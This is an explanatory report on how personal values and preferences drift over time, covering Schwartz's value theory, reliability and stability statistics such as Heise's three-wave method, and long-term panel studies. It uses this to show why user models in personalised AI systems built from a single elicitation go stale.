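# How personal values change over time, and what a single elicitation misses when building user models

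## What a user model assumes about a person's values

Personalised AI systems adapt their output to each person with a user model, which is whatever the system stores or learns about that person to predict or serve them. The model can be a text profile, a list of memory notes or a set of trained parameters. It usually comes from one questionnaire, one batch of ratings or a few conversations, and the system then keeps using it as if the person had not changed.

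Suppose Joan sells medical equipment and spends her days in a car. She tells her software assistant that she wants short answers without reasons, because she reads them on her phone in car parks. The assistant saves the note "prefers brief answers, no explanations". Eight months later she takes an office job reviewing contracts, where she has to justify every recommendation to a lawyer. The assistant still adds the note to every conversation, so she gets one-line answers that she can't use. The note records a preference she no longer holds. It is harder to say whether her values also changed. She may have left sales because she had come to care more about a settled life than about freedom, or because the new office was closer to home.

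This report is about how much people's values and preferences change over days, weeks and years, how asking the same questions again can separate real change from noise in the answers, and what this means for anyone building models of individual users.

### Values, preferences and how psychologists measure them

A value is a broad goal that guides a person across many situations, such as security or independence. A preference is a liking for, or choice of, one option over another in a given setting, such as Joan's wish for short answers. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, make the same distinction and also separate both from beliefs, which concern what a person takes to be true. A finding about one need not hold for another. For example, Joan could reverse many of her preferences in the week she changes jobs without any change in her values.

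Much of the research on values uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. As Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, explains it, values represent the goals that people need in order to meet their biological needs, coordinate with others and keep their groups alive. Everyone faces those demands, so he expects people in every culture to recognise the same values. He places two values close together if one action can serve both, and far apart if pursuing one gets in the way of the other. The result is a circle of ten values in four higher-order groups, which form two opposed pairs:

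- Openness to change (self-direction, stimulation, hedonism) stands opposite conservation (security, conformity, tradition).
- Self-enhancement (power, achievement) stands opposite self-transcendence (benevolence, which is care for people close by, and universalism, which extends to all people and to nature).

Someone who avoids risks for the sake of security also misses new experiences (Borg, Hermann and colleagues, 2019, *Do the PVQ and the IRVS scales for personal values support Schwartz's value circle...*). Schwartz (2022) holds that people everywhere feel the pull between opposed groups of values. Neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle of values blend into one another, so the borders between them are partly a matter of convenience, and a later version of the theory divides the same circle into 19 values. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues,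 2025) recovered both the 19 values and the four groups in the answers of 9,590 Chinese participants.

The usual instrument for measuring values is the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Respondents read short descriptions of people and mark how much each person resembles them. GESIS, a German social-science institute, documents the 21-item version that the European Social Survey adopted in 2002. Two of its portraits measure security. One describes a person who wants to live in secure surroundings, and the other describes a person who wants a strong state that keeps citizens safe. The scale runs from 1 ("very much like me") to 6 ("not like me at all"), and researchers reverse the scores so that higher numbers mean greater importance. If Joan marks 1 for the first portrait and 2 for the second, her reversed scores are 6 and 5, and her security score is their mean, 5.5.

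To find Joan's priorities, researchers then subtract her average over all 21 items from her score for each value. Borg and Bardi say the usual reason for centring scores this way is that some people agree with nearly everything. If Joan's average is 4.2, her centred security score is +1.3. If her raw stimulation score is 3.0, her centred score is −1.2, so security is a much higher priority for her than stimulation.

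Centring can change a person's score on a value even when their answers about that value stay the same. If, a year later, Joan answers the two security items exactly as before but rates the other 19 half a point higher on average, her overall average rises to about 4.65 and her centred security score falls from +1.3 to about +0.85. The lower score reflects a drop in security relative to everything else she rated. The average that researchers subtract may also carry information. Borg and colleagues report that people with a higher average tend to be more optimistic and feel that their lives have a clear direction.

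The scores are also fairly rough. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than measurement error. Psychologists often estimate it with Cronbach's alpha, which is based on how well the answers to related items agree. Schwartz lists an average alpha of 0.57 for the ten values on the 21-item version, which would mean that over two fifths of the variance is noise. That probably overstates the noise a little, since most scores rest on two items, and the pair for power combines wanting to be rich with wanting respect and obedience. The revised 57-item version reaches 0.77 for the same ten values. Pooling items into the four broad groups raises reliability further, and *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults* (2025) gives figures of 0.81 to 0.90 for a Polish version. A developer can therefore get a more reliable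 profile by giving up detail.

### Where personalisation freezes the user

Systems personalise in two basic ways. One is to store text about the user and add it to the prompt, the text that a language model receives before it writes. When Joan makes a remark, the software condenses it into a note. At the start of later conversations, it inserts her whole profile or searches for the notes that seem relevant. The model's parameters can be the same for every user. Writing the note fixes Joan's view as it was when she made the remark, and most of the harm comes from condensing it. She gave a reason for her instruction (the phone, the car parks) that would have shown when it ceased to apply, but the software left it out.

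The other way is to train parameters on a person's ratings, which Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, call the more heavyweight option. A common recipe shows Joan pairs of answers and has her pick the better one. Training then looks for a scoring function r that makes her choices likely under the formula

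P(Joan picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The larger the gap between the two scores, the more confident the prediction, and the system then favours answers with high scores. The formula doesn't include time, so a choice from March counts as much as one from October. After the last rating, the function doesn't change until someone retrains it. Joan can read and delete a memory note, but she can't do that with a parameter.

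### Four explanations for one answer

Either kind of user model starts from a snapshot, a measurement of a person's values or preferences taken in a single session. Joan's "very much like me" for the person who wants secure surroundings could have come about in at least four ways:

- She cares about security, has done so for years and will go on doing so.
- Burglars broke into the flat next door on Sunday, and she filled in the questionnaire on Tuesday. Schwartz allows for this: people's priorities in a given situation may vary around their general ones.
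- She misread the portrait or ticked the wrong box.
- She had never thought about the matter, and put an answer together from whatever came to mind when she read the item.

The mark on the page is the same in all four cases. Adding more items to the same session would reduce the error from a slip of the pen, because random slips tend to cancel out. It would not correct for the burglary, which pushes every answer about security in the same direction. The burglary may even make the score look more reliable, because the answers agree better with each other.

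Yun and colleagues had 20 people text a chatbot for a month and compared an AI system's guesses about their values with the participants' own answers on the 57-item questionnaire of Schwartz's values. The match was moderate, and the system overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. They chose Schwartz's values partly because these stay relatively stable through life. If the values are stable, a gap between guess and answer is the system's mistake. To the extent that they shift, some of the gap depends on the day the person answered.

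### Are there stable preferences to find?

The idea that people make up their answers when asked comes from experiments on choice. The psychologist Slovic reviewed two decades of them in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). In one, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino two bets. The safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Each bet is worth nine chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. The gamblers then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put the higher price on the long shot.

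The economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen objections to findings of this kind and designed an experiment to address them, but they still found the reversals. Later work traced about 90% of reversals to the difference between choosing and pricing, mostly because people overprice bets with a small chance of a large prize. This is probably because a question about dollars draws attention to the dollars on offer. When the prizes were instead things such as cinema passes or restaurant dinners, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

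The best argument for the construction view is that two methods that ought to rank the bets in the same order give opposite orders, and a change in the gambler is an unlikely explanation. Simon and co-authors (2008), summarising the wider literature, add that people are often unsure what they prefer and change their preferences while deciding. If a developer builds a user model from Joan's star ratings in spring and her choices between pairs in autumn, her favourites may change because the method changed.

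It is less clear how far the argument reaches. The two bets had the same average value, so people had little reason to prefer either one. Slovic also reports that two teams eventually eliminated the reversals in experimental markets by using repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. And a choice between gambles is a preference in the narrow sense, so it reveals little about whether someone's attachment to tradition forms when a survey item mentions it.

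Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, defend nearly the opposite position. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everybody. Their best reason for assuming constant tastes is methodological, since the assumption makes an economist keep looking for changes in prices, income, time or skill instead of ending the explanation at "her tastes changed".

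Their example is a person who hears good music and comes to want more of it. They write the person's satisfaction as U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else. People produce M themselves from listening time and accumulated skill. Listening now adds to skill later, so an hour at a concert yields more appreciation than it used to. Because each unit of appreciation then takes less time to produce, the person consumes more of it, while the function U never changes.

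Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove their thesis directly and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. Their claim that tastes are the same for everybody has held up less well. A 2014 field experiment with the same title as their paper, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, measured attitudes to risk, competitiveness and confidence, and found considerable differences between people at a single point in time.

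A static user model can become wrong even if a person's tastes never change. On Stigler and Becker's account, Joan may always have wanted to get her work done with the least effort. In the car, reading took a lot of effort. At her desk, an unexplained recommendation takes more effort than an explained one, because she has to reconstruct the reasons. The note about her is now wrong because it recorded what she chose in circumstances that no longer hold. Both views therefore give reasons to distrust an old record of choices, but they suggest different fixes. If Joan's underlying tastes are constant, a system could store her circumstances along with her choices and work out again what suits her. If she builds her preferences as she goes, it would have to record how each question was worded and expect different wordings to produce different answers. Broad values might well behave more like Stigler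 and Becker's tastes, and narrow preferences more like the choices between bets that Slovic describes.

### What "stable" can mean

Finding out takes at least two waves, that is, rounds of measurement with the same people. Even then "stable" has several meanings. Here are invented raw security scores for Joan and two colleagues:

| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Joan | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Karl | 4.5 | 4.5 |
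| Lena | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| Average | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Mean-level change is a rise or fall in the average importance that a group gives to a value, and there is none in this group. Rank-order stability is the degree to which people keep their positions relative to one another, which researchers usually express as a correlation between waves. Here it is −1, because Joan and Lena have swapped places. It would be correct to report that the group's values held steady, but that would not help a system that serves Joan.

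The average can also change while the order stays the same, as it would have if all three scores had risen by half a point. Individual scores can change even when the average stays the same and the correlation is perfect. If Joan had gone from 5.5 to 6.0 and Lena from 3.5 to 3.0, the average would still be 4.5 and the correlation would be 1.

Within-person variation means the differences between one person's own scores across moments or situations. Suppose Joan answers on five evenings in the same fortnight and scores 5.5, 4.0, 5.0, 3.5 and 4.5. Her average is 4.5, but the five include both of her scores in the table, 5.5 and 3.5. The two-point fall between the waves could therefore be ordinary variation between evenings rather than drift, which is a lasting change in the underlying value or preference. We can't tell which it was from two waves without an estimate of how much her scores normally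 fluctuate.

### Calls for long-term measurement

Some AI researchers have begun to ask for data of this kind. In the position paper *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that research on language models focuses too much on single sessions. A user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may just be curious, but ten mentions spread over ten weekly conversations could be a warning sign, even though the amount of text is similar. They ask for measures of how people change as they use chatbots, datasets that cover long periods, and training methods that take lasting effects into account. Ziems and colleagues list adaptability to users' evolving goals among the criteria developers should use to judge a model.

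Mitchell and colleagues argue that a static profile of someone's traits or values may be adequate for one session but becomes unreliable over months as the person's life and goals change. They base this on general considerations about human development and do not estimate how fast it happens. The controlled studies they review last three to twelve weeks and mostly track outcomes such as loneliness, intimacy and dependence on the chatbot.

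## How repeated measurement separates change from noise

To estimate how fast values drift, researchers first have to take out the part of any difference between waves that is only noise. Psychologists usually start by treating an observed score as a true score plus an error:

X = T + E

Joan's true score is the average she would get if she could answer the same questions many times without remembering her earlier answers. The error in any one score is the difference between it and that average. The standard assumption is that errors are uncorrelated with true scores and with each other.

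Now suppose a few hundred people fill in the same questionnaire twice and a researcher correlates the two sets of scores. Noise lowers this test–retest correlation, and so does any real reshuffling of people's positions in between. If R is the reliability and s12 is the correlation between the true scores at the two waves (the true stability), then

r12 = R × s12

A test-retest correlation of 0.60 could come from a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.60 and people who kept their positions exactly, from a perfectly reliable questionnaire and a true stability of 0.60, or from a reliability of 0.75 and a stability of 0.80. Valera's *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability* explains that a single correlation gives one equation with two unknowns. The difference matters to a developer because low reliability means the system should ask Joan more questions now, while low stability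 means more questions now won't help and the system should ask her again next year.

Published figures on values often don't separate change from noise. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, had 2,875 Australian adults pick the most and least important values from small sets in 2017 and again in 2019. The correlations between the two years ranged from 0.42 to 0.75 across 20 values and averaged 0.55, compared with an average of 0.75 for personality traits in the same project. If the values measure had a reliability of 0.60, the true stability of values would average 0.92. If its reliability were 0.80, the true stability would be 0.69. So values may change faster than traits, or the values measure may be noisier. Telling these explanations apart requires a middle wave, and the project also collected data in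 2018.

### What a third wave adds

The sociologist David Heise published the solution in 1969. With three waves there are three correlations:

r12 = R × s12

r23 = R × s23

r13 = R × s12 × s23

In the last line the two stabilities multiply because Heise assumed that people's true scores at the first wave affect those at the third only by way of the second. Multiplying the first two lines gives R twice and each stability once. Dividing by the third line cancels the stabilities and leaves

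R = r12 × r23 / r13

Suppose neighbouring waves correlate at 0.60 and the first and third at 0.50. Then the reliability R is 0.36 / 0.50 = 0.72. The true stability is 0.60 / 0.72 = 0.83 over one interval and 0.50 / 0.72 = 0.69 over both. Someone who saw only the 0.60 might think people were changing about twice as much as they were. R Documentation's *heise* explains how to run this calculation in the statistics language R.

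A third measurement can show that a low correlation between the first two reflects real change rather than a poor test. Valera tested 74 adults on their knowledge of a family-planning method before a three-day course, immediately after it and six months later. The first two tests correlated at only 0.59, but Heise's formula, which uses all three, gave a reliability of 0.98 and a true stability of 0.60. On those estimates, the test was excellent and the course had changed how participants ranked in knowledge.

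For personality traits, the correction goes the other way. Replication Index's *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019) describes how the psychologist James Conley compared retest correlations over different intervals and estimated a true stability of 0.98 per year, which compounds to 0.82 over ten years. The reliabilities in the studies he used ranged from about 0.4 to 0.9, so the same true stability would appear as a ten-year correlation of 0.33 on the least reliable instrument and 0.74 on the most reliable.

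Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, applied Heise's method to 265 items from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American households. They used a panel that answered in 2006, 2008 and 2010. Reliability averaged 0.88 for facts and 0.69 for beliefs and values. The belief and value items are mostly single questions on particular topics, so they are narrower than Schwartz's values. Hout and Hastings also checked the method against facts that can't change, such as a respondent's month of birth or childhood religion. The true stability of these facts should be 1, and the estimates were close to that.

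The gap between facts and self-descriptions also appears outside the United States. In *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures*, Antoun and Cernat (2026) fitted a five-wave version of the model to household panels from seven countries. They estimated reliability at about 0.94 for factual items and 0.77 for people's ratings of their own health and satisfaction.

### When the formula fails

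Heise's result depends on his assumption that the first wave has no direct effect on the third. Hout and Hastings suspect that the recession of 2007–09 violated it for questions about work. Someone who had a job in 2006 and lost it by 2008 was probably more likely to be working again in 2010 than someone who had been out of work all along. Values could behave similarly. If Joan has cared about security all her adult life and then has one carefree year, she is more likely to return to a high score than someone who never cared about it. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that even small violations of this assumption can bias the estimates badly.

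Heise also assumed the same reliability in every wave. But reliability depends on how much people differ as well as on how noisy their answers are. If a crisis makes some people anxious and leaves others unconcerned, true scores spread out and reliability rises, even though each person's answers are as noisy as before. Wiley and Wiley therefore proposed a variant in 1970 that holds the amount of error constant across waves and lets reliability vary. Both methods give the same reliability estimate for the middle wave.

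The errors must also be unrelated across waves. This assumption fails if people remember their previous answers or if someone always uses the top end of the scale. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, point out that such a lasting bias looks the same as a lasting disposition. Repeating the question therefore can't reveal the bias.

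Even when the assumptions hold, the estimates can be erratic. Valera estimated a true stability of 1.007 for an attitude scale in a sample of 30 students, and Hout and Hastings estimated a reliability of 10.0 for one item, though neither quantity can exceed 1. The reliability formula divides by the correlation between the first and third waves, so the estimate can become very large when that correlation is near zero. For example, if adjacent waves correlate at 0.30 and the first and third at 0.009, the estimated reliability is 10. Antoun and Cernat had to refit 49 of their 291 models with a different method because those models had failed or given negative variances.

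Correlations also miss any change that everyone shares, such as a half-point rise in every score. Saunders (1954), in *On the Stability of Psychological Measures*, recommended looking for instability in the mean, the variance, and people's ranking after a correction for unreliability.

### How the correlation changes with the interval

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, describe two ways in which someone might come to answer a question differently from year to year. In their "settled dispositions" model, each answer is the person's fixed level plus some passing influence:

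answer = fixed level + passing influence

In their "active updating" model, each answer starts from the last one:

answer = previous answer + new influence

Suppose a burglary next door raises Joan's security score this week. If her disposition is settled, her score will return to its usual level. But if her values are changing, her later answers will start from the higher score.

Each process produces its own pattern of correlations. If people vary around fixed levels, their scores a year apart are no more alike than their scores ten years apart, so the correlation stays flat as the interval grows. If changes accumulate, the correlation keeps falling. There is also a mixed case, in which people have a fixed level but their departures from it take a while to fade. Here are the correlations that each would produce, with invented figures:

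| Intervals between the two measurements | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level plus noise | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Steady drift plus noise | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Fixed level, slowly fading departures, noise | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The steady-drift row uses the worked example, with a reliability of 0.72 and a true stability of 0.83 per interval. In the mixed row, 40% of the variance is fixed, 40% comes from departures that halve with each interval, and 20% is error, so the reliability is 0.80. The first two columns are identical in both rows, so someone who applied Heise's formula to three equally spaced waves would estimate a reliability of 0.72 either way and conclude that values drift steadily. By the tenth interval, a user model built on the steady drifters would be nearly useless, while one built on people in the mixed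 case would keep much of the usefulness it had after two intervals.

A random-intercept panel model handles the mixed case by giving each person their own level (the random intercept) and estimating how much of a departure from that level carries over to the next wave. Without the personal level, Karl's lifelong concern for security would be misread as last year's answer influencing this year's. With it, a researcher can check whether Karl, who was more worried than usual for him in March, is still more worried than usual in September. Separating the personal level, the carry-over and the error takes four waves, because three equally spaced waves give too few distinct correlations.

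Vaisey and Kiley used a similar model, with a fixed term for each person and a carry-over from the previous answer. They had 536 sets of three-wave data from the General Social Survey, covering 183 questions on attitudes and behaviour. For each set, they compared the best model without carry-over (the fixed-level model) against the best model with it (the updating model). The fixed-level model fitted better in 71% of cases and the updating model in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Only three questions favoured updating in all three panels, and one of them was whether the respondent had a gun at home, which is reassuring because a change in gun ownership should carry over to later answers.

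People with settled dispositions can still give very different answers from one wave to the next, but the observed differences mostly didn't last. Vaisey and Kiley can't say how many people made lasting changes where the updating model fit better, though they suspect it was often a small minority. Their panels covered four years each. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) notes that longer panels do find lasting changes after major life transitions, and a four-year window will catch few of those transitions per person.

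### States, traits and errors

When Joan answered on five evenings in one fortnight, some of the movement in her scores may have been real. She may have cared more about security on the evening after she read about a burglary than on the evening after a party. Latent state–trait models make room for this by splitting a score into three parts:

score = trait + state + error

The trait is what stays the same about a person across occasions, the state is what is true of the person on a given occasion, and the error is inaccuracy in the measurement, such as a mismarked answer.

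To separate a temporary state from measurement error, a researcher needs at least two measurements on each occasion. Suppose many people fill in two equivalent half-questionnaires each time. Two halves from the same evening correlate at 0.80, and two halves from different months correlate at 0.55. Halves from different months share only the trait, so the trait accounts for 55% of the variance. Halves from the same evening also share the state, which accounts for another 25%. The remaining 20% is error.

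Cronbach's alpha comes from a single session, so it can't separate trait from state. *Recent Proposals to Estimate Transient Error* objects that people define reliability as consistency across occasions and then measure it with a statistic that can't show it. In the invented example, alpha for one half of the questionnaire would be around 0.80 (if its items agree with each other as well as the two halves do), but only 0.55 of the variance would help predict next month's answers.

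A simpler measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of all variance in repeated scores that lies between persons:

ICC = variance between persons / (variance between persons + variance within persons)

If people's long-run averages have a variance of 1.62 and their scores vary around those averages with a variance of 0.63, the ICC is 1.62 / 2.25 = 0.72. With one score per occasion, the within-person variance includes both temporary changes in the person and measurement error.

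That limits what we can conclude from a low ICC. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, took three posts from different forums by each of 1,667 Reddit users. They extracted features from each post with two methods and had a language model fill in questionnaires on personality, values and other traits as if it had written the post. Only 26–28% of the variance lay between users, and they attribute the rest to context, but they estimated state and error together. Their main argument against noise is that the ICCs were nearly the same for all 26 scales and both methods. Scoring that was equally noisy across scales and methods would also produce similar ICCs.

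More worryingly, the two methods correlated at only 0.06 on average when they scored the same scale for the same posts. Harry and colleagues attribute this to calibration, but a correlation doesn't change when one method gives higher or more widely spread scores than the other. They also report that the two methods' profiles of a single post correlated at 0.71 on average, but part of that may be because some scales run higher than others for everyone. The within-person share is best taken as an upper limit on how much context matters, because an unknown amount of it is error.

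### Has this one person changed?

Most of the statistics so far describe groups, and a user model has to decide about Joan. The reliable change index compares the difference between her two scores with the difference that noise alone would typically produce. Breit, Scherrer and Preckel (2022) include it among their methods for assessing the stability of intelligence scores. If SD is the standard deviation of scores in the population, then

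index = (second score − first score) / (SD × √(2 × (1 − R)))

The 2 accounts for the error in both scores. Values beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur only 5% of the time if nothing had changed.

With a standard deviation of 1.5 and a reliability of 0.72, the denominator is 1.5 × √0.56 = 1.12. Joan's score would have to move by 1.96 × 1.12, or about 2.2 points on a scale from 1 to 6, to count as a reliable change. Her fall from 5.5 to 3.5 is only 2 points. Her scores over the five evenings also suggest noise, because their standard deviation is 0.79, almost exactly the error that a reliability of 0.72 implies.

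Whether Joan's two-point fall counts as a change depends on which reliability is used. With the half-questionnaires from the invented example, an alpha of 0.80 would put the threshold at 1.9 points, and the fall would count. The correlation of 0.55 across months would raise the threshold to 2.8, and the fall would not count. The correlation across occasions is the better choice for studying drift, because a bad evening then counts as noise.

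Averaging several sessions is the most direct way to make the test more sensitive. If Joan answered on five separate evenings at each wave and the errors were independent, the threshold would fall from 2.2 points to about 1. Lowering the 95% standard would require no extra sessions but would produce many more false alarms. Even at 95%, a system tracking ten values in 1,000 people who hadn't changed would flag about 500 changes. A movement below the threshold isn't evidence that Joan stayed the same. It may be more sensible for the system to move its estimate part of the way towards each new answer, as Kalman-type updating does, than to wait for a change large enough to overturn the old profile.

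The index also assumes that everyone's scores are equally noisy, which is doubtful for values. Lake and colleagues found that the values people considered more important were usually more stable. For the value of having money and possessions, the correlation over two years was 0.92 around the 80th percentile of importance and 0.25 around the 20th. They argue that measurement error is unlikely to explain the pattern, because their method should be noisiest in the middle of the scale, but stability tended to rise from bottom to top. Whatever the cause, a two-point shift in a value Joan hardly cares about probably deserves less attention than the same shift in one she puts first.

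### When the scale changes its meaning

All of these calculations require the same answer to mean the same thing at each wave, which psychologists call measurement invariance. For two security items, this would mean that a given change in how much someone cares about security moves each item's answer as much in one wave as in the other, and that someone whose concern hasn't changed gives the same answers on average.

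Suppose Joan used to read "secure surroundings" as a question about a quiet life, but after the burglary she reads it as a question about door locks. Her score on that item may jump while her answer about a strong state stays the same. With several items per value, a researcher can identify the item that changed differently from the others and leave it free to change when estimating the underlying value. With only two items per value, as in the 21-item questionnaire, it is hard to tell which one shifted.

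Response shift is harder to catch because it can affect all the items at once. Joan's new colleagues in the contracts office are very cautious. Next to them, she no longer feels like someone who values security, and she marks "a little like me" where she used to mark "very much like me". Her behaviour and goals are the same, but her standard of comparison has changed. One remedy is to have her rate her earlier self by today's standard and compare that rating with her current answer. This relies on her memory of her earlier self, which may be no more accurate than her first answer.

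A question's wording can also affect how much passing circumstances influence the answer. In Antoun and Cernat's panels, some surveys asked about people's current health and others about their health in general, and the two versions differed in reliability. If a system asks Joan in March what she "generally" wants and in October what she wants "right now", her answers may differ because the wording changed.

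### Asking changes the answer, and people leave

Repeated measurement also affects participants, and the effect of earlier rounds of questions on their later answers is called panel conditioning. A system that asks Joan every month how much she values tradition might get her thinking about it, and she could end up valuing it more, or merely learn to give a consistent answer. Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017), in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, found convincing evidence that earlier interviews affected answers to at least some questions in that survey.

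If people learn to answer more consistently as they repeat a survey, reliability should rise, but the evidence that it does is mixed. Antoun and Cernat cite a British panel in which reliability rose over 11 waves. In their own data, it stayed about level overall, although it rose in South Korea and fell in Britain after 2009, when the British data switch to a successor survey. If practice does make people more consistent, their later scores may become more predictable without their values becoming more stable.

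People also drop out, often for reasons related to what the study measures. Of the 7,453 people who gave Lake and colleagues their values in 2017, only 39% were in the final two-year sample. Those who stayed were older and gave more weight to security and following rules, and less to stimulation, pleasure and achievement. Comparing the average of everyone in 2017 with the average of those left in 2019 would have made the population seem to turn cautious even if no one had changed. Comparing only the people present in both waves avoids that error, but the result then describes people who keep answering surveys. If the people whose lives are changing most are also the ones who stop replying, even this comparison will make values look too stable. An assistant would have the same problem with users who ignore its questions.

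People selected for an extreme score will tend to score closer to the average the next time, even if their values haven't changed. This is regression to the mean. Suppose the population averages 4.5 on security and a system singles out users who scored 6.0. Some of them do care that much about security, but others scored high largely because of measurement error that day. With a reliability of 0.72 and no real change, their average at the next wave should be 4.5 + 0.72 × 1.5 = 5.58. If a company had shown these users reassuring messages in the meantime, it could easily credit the messages for a drop of 0.42 that would have happened without them.

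### Designing a study that can tell the difference

These problems lead to a few rules for anyone who wants to measure drift, whether in a survey or through an assistant.

- Use at least three waves. Two can't separate reliability from stability. A fourth makes it possible to tell steady drift from departures that fade.
- Repeat some of the measurement within each session, for example with two equivalent half-questionnaires. The agreement between the halves gives the error on the day, and comparing it with the agreement across sessions gives the state.
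- Vary the intervals. Valera warns that a retest after a day or a few days can look too good because people remember their answers, while a retest after several months mixes in real change. Asking some people after three weeks, others after three months and others after a year would show whether the correlation stays flat, levels off or keeps falling.
- Include a comparison group or period. People who answer for the first time when others are on their fourth round can reveal panel conditioning, provided the researcher allows for dropout. Several measurements before an event such as a new job or a new version of the assistant show how much people's scores were already moving. If the study selects people for their extreme scores, it needs a second group with equally extreme scores whom it leaves alone.

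## Panel surveys of values over years

Few surveys of values meet all of those conditions, but some have asked the same adults the same questions for a decade or more. Most participants roughly kept their places relative to one another. People in their twenties changed more than older people, and much of the change between a person's consecutive answers was temporary.

### Germany, 1990 to 2017

In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) studied people born between about 1965 and 1978 from two German panels. The first is a household survey of the general population, in which 7,833 of these people answered questions about their goals in life in up to eight waves from 1990 to 2016, as their average age rose from 21 to 45. The second is a panel of peace activists and sympathisers, 242 of whom rated ten values every three and a half years from 1999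 to 2017.

Neither panel used the Portrait Values Questionnaire, so the team gave it to another 1,027 people along with the items from both panels. The items mostly fell in the expected parts of Schwartz's circle, but the match is loose in places. In the household survey, "conservation" consists of wanting a happy relationship and wanting children, which differs from obeying rules or respecting tradition.

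In the general population, the correlations between ages 21 and 23 ranged from 0.35 to 0.55 across the four groups of values. Between 42 and 46 they ranged from 0.56 to 0.72, even though that gap was twice as long. These ranges are safer than the figures for conservation or self-transcendence alone, because the paper's table of correlations and its fitted curves disagree about which of the two started higher. Some of the rise could come from steadier answering, because the team didn't correct for unreliability, or from the many new families who joined the survey in 2010. The activists' correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.69 and showed no general rise with age, though their openness to change became more stable and their conservation less stable.

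Average scores also changed. On the household survey's four-point scale, conservation rose by nearly 0.4 over 26 years and openness to change fell by slightly more. Most of the change happened between people's mid-twenties and mid-thirties. Among the activists, conservation rose by half a point on a nine-point scale, while openness fell by about 0.2 during their thirties and then returned to its starting level.

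Smallenbroek and colleagues conclude that values keep developing throughout adulthood, noting that over 40% of the variance in the activists' scores was within persons. But that share includes temporary changes and error, and steady trends over time explained only about 3 to 6% of the variance.

A small share of the variance can still mean a sizeable change for one person, which group averages would not show. The standard deviation of the activists' individual trends was about 0.17 points per four years. Over 18 years, someone whose trend was one standard deviation above average would have gained about 0.77 points relative to the average activist, which is more than half the standard deviation between people in 1999.

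### Twelve years in the Netherlands

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people who were between 16 and 84 years old in 2008. All of them answered seven waves of the same internet survey up to 2020. The survey used 36 items from an older list by the psychologist Milton Rokeach, which the team sorted into nine of Schwartz's ten values (all but tradition). Stimulation and power were measured with one item each.

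Scores one year apart correlated at 0.53 on average, and so did scores three years apart. Over twelve years, the correlation was 0.44. Most of the mismatch between people's answers in 2008 and 2020 had therefore appeared by 2009, too soon for slow drift to have caused it. If steady drift produced the whole decline from 0.53 to 0.44, the true stability would be about 0.98 per year, or 0.81 over twelve years. These figures may somewhat overstate stability, because only 24% of the people who answered the values questions in 2008 took part in every later wave, and those who did were older.

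Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of the nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. This is closer to what a user model needs, because it concerns a person's own priorities rather than their place in a population. The median correlation was 0.70, but a quarter of participants had correlations below 0.47. Even the median overstates how stable people's distinctive priorities were, because the rankings of two strangers would also tend to agree. Most people put benevolence near the top and stimulation near the bottom.

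The youngest participants changed most. Among Millennials, whose average age in 2008 was 21, people's positions on a value correlated at 0.34 over the twelve years, compared with 0.47 among baby boomers. For self-direction, the figures were 0.27 and 0.57. The sample included only 106 Millennials, so their figures are less certain.

### Ageing, generation and period

A survey taken in a single year can't show whether people come to care more about security as they age, even if it finds that older people care more about it. The older participants were also born earlier, and they may have valued security just as much at 20.

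Suppose that a person's score changes by *a* for each year of age, by *p* for each calendar year (because of events that affect everyone) and by *c* for each later year of birth:

score = a × age + p × calendar year + c × year of birth

A single survey compares people of different ages in the same year. Someone a year older was also born a year earlier, so the two people's scores differ by a − c, where a is the effect of being a year older and c is the effect of being born a year later. A panel follows the same people, so their birth years stay fixed. Each year they age while the calendar year also advances, so their scores change by a + p, where p is the effect of one calendar year passing.

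Even with both figures, we have only two equations for three unknowns, which are the effects of ageing, historical period and year of birth. If scores are 0.02 higher per year of age in the single survey and also rise by 0.02 per year in the panel, ageing alone could explain both figures. The same figures would also result if ageing had no effect, changes in society raised everyone's score by 0.02 a year, and each later year of birth lowered it by 0.02. Choosing between these explanations requires a further assumption, such as that public events affect young and old alike.

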